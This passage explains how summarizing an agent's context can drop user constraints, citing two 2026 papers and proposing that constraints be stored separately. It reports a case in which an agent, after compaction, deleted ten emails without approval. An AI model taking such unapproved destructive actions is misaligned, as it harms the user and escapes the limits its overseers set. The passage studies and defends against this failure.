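Summaries can also remove the instructions that constrained a model's behavior. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), summarizing barely changed the task scores of models with 1-million-token context windows. In real sessions, however, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than they dropped descriptions of what to build. An operator who judged the summaries by task scores would not notice that these instructions were missing.

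*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that at most 28.6% of such side constraints survived in natural coding sessions. In one example, a summary dropped a user's constraint from an email task, and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval. Summarizing can therefore itself cause an abrupt shift, because it replaces most of the context in a single step. The paper proposes extracting the constraints and storing them separately from the summary. An operator can then clear the examples that caused a shift without deleting the user's constraints.
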